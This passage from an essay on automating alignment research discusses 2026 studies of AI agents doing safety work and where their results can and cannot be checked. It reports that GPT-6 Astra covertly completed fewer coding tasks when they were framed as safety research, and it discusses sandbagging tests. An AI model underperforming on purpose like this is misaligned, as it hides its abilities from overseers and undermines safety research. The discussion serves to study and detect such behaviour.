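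That last condition is a serious one. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents studied how a strong model can learn from a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two, compared with 23% for two human researchers, at a cost of about $18,000. But their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. OpenAI's November 2026 report, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes another obstacle. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, compared with about 16% when they presented them as capabilities research.

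Cheap agents raise D for any safety problem with a reliable score, because a company can set them to work on it over a weekend. They raise D much less for tasks where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such tasks are common throughout alignment research and that human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Agents could then make systematic errors that nobody detects, and a developer could deploy a misaligned system believing it was safe.

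Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that researchers can now measure progress in many areas of alignment, and that agents can partly make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. He also admits that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite focusing much of its 2025 research on supervising them. One reader replied that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while many copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

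Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. Under this division of labor, a researcher interested in sandbagging would do better to build a trustworthy test of hidden abilities than to develop a training method that improves the score on an existing test. Agents could probably find the training method within days, but they would have no reliable score for judging whether a new test detects hidden abilities.
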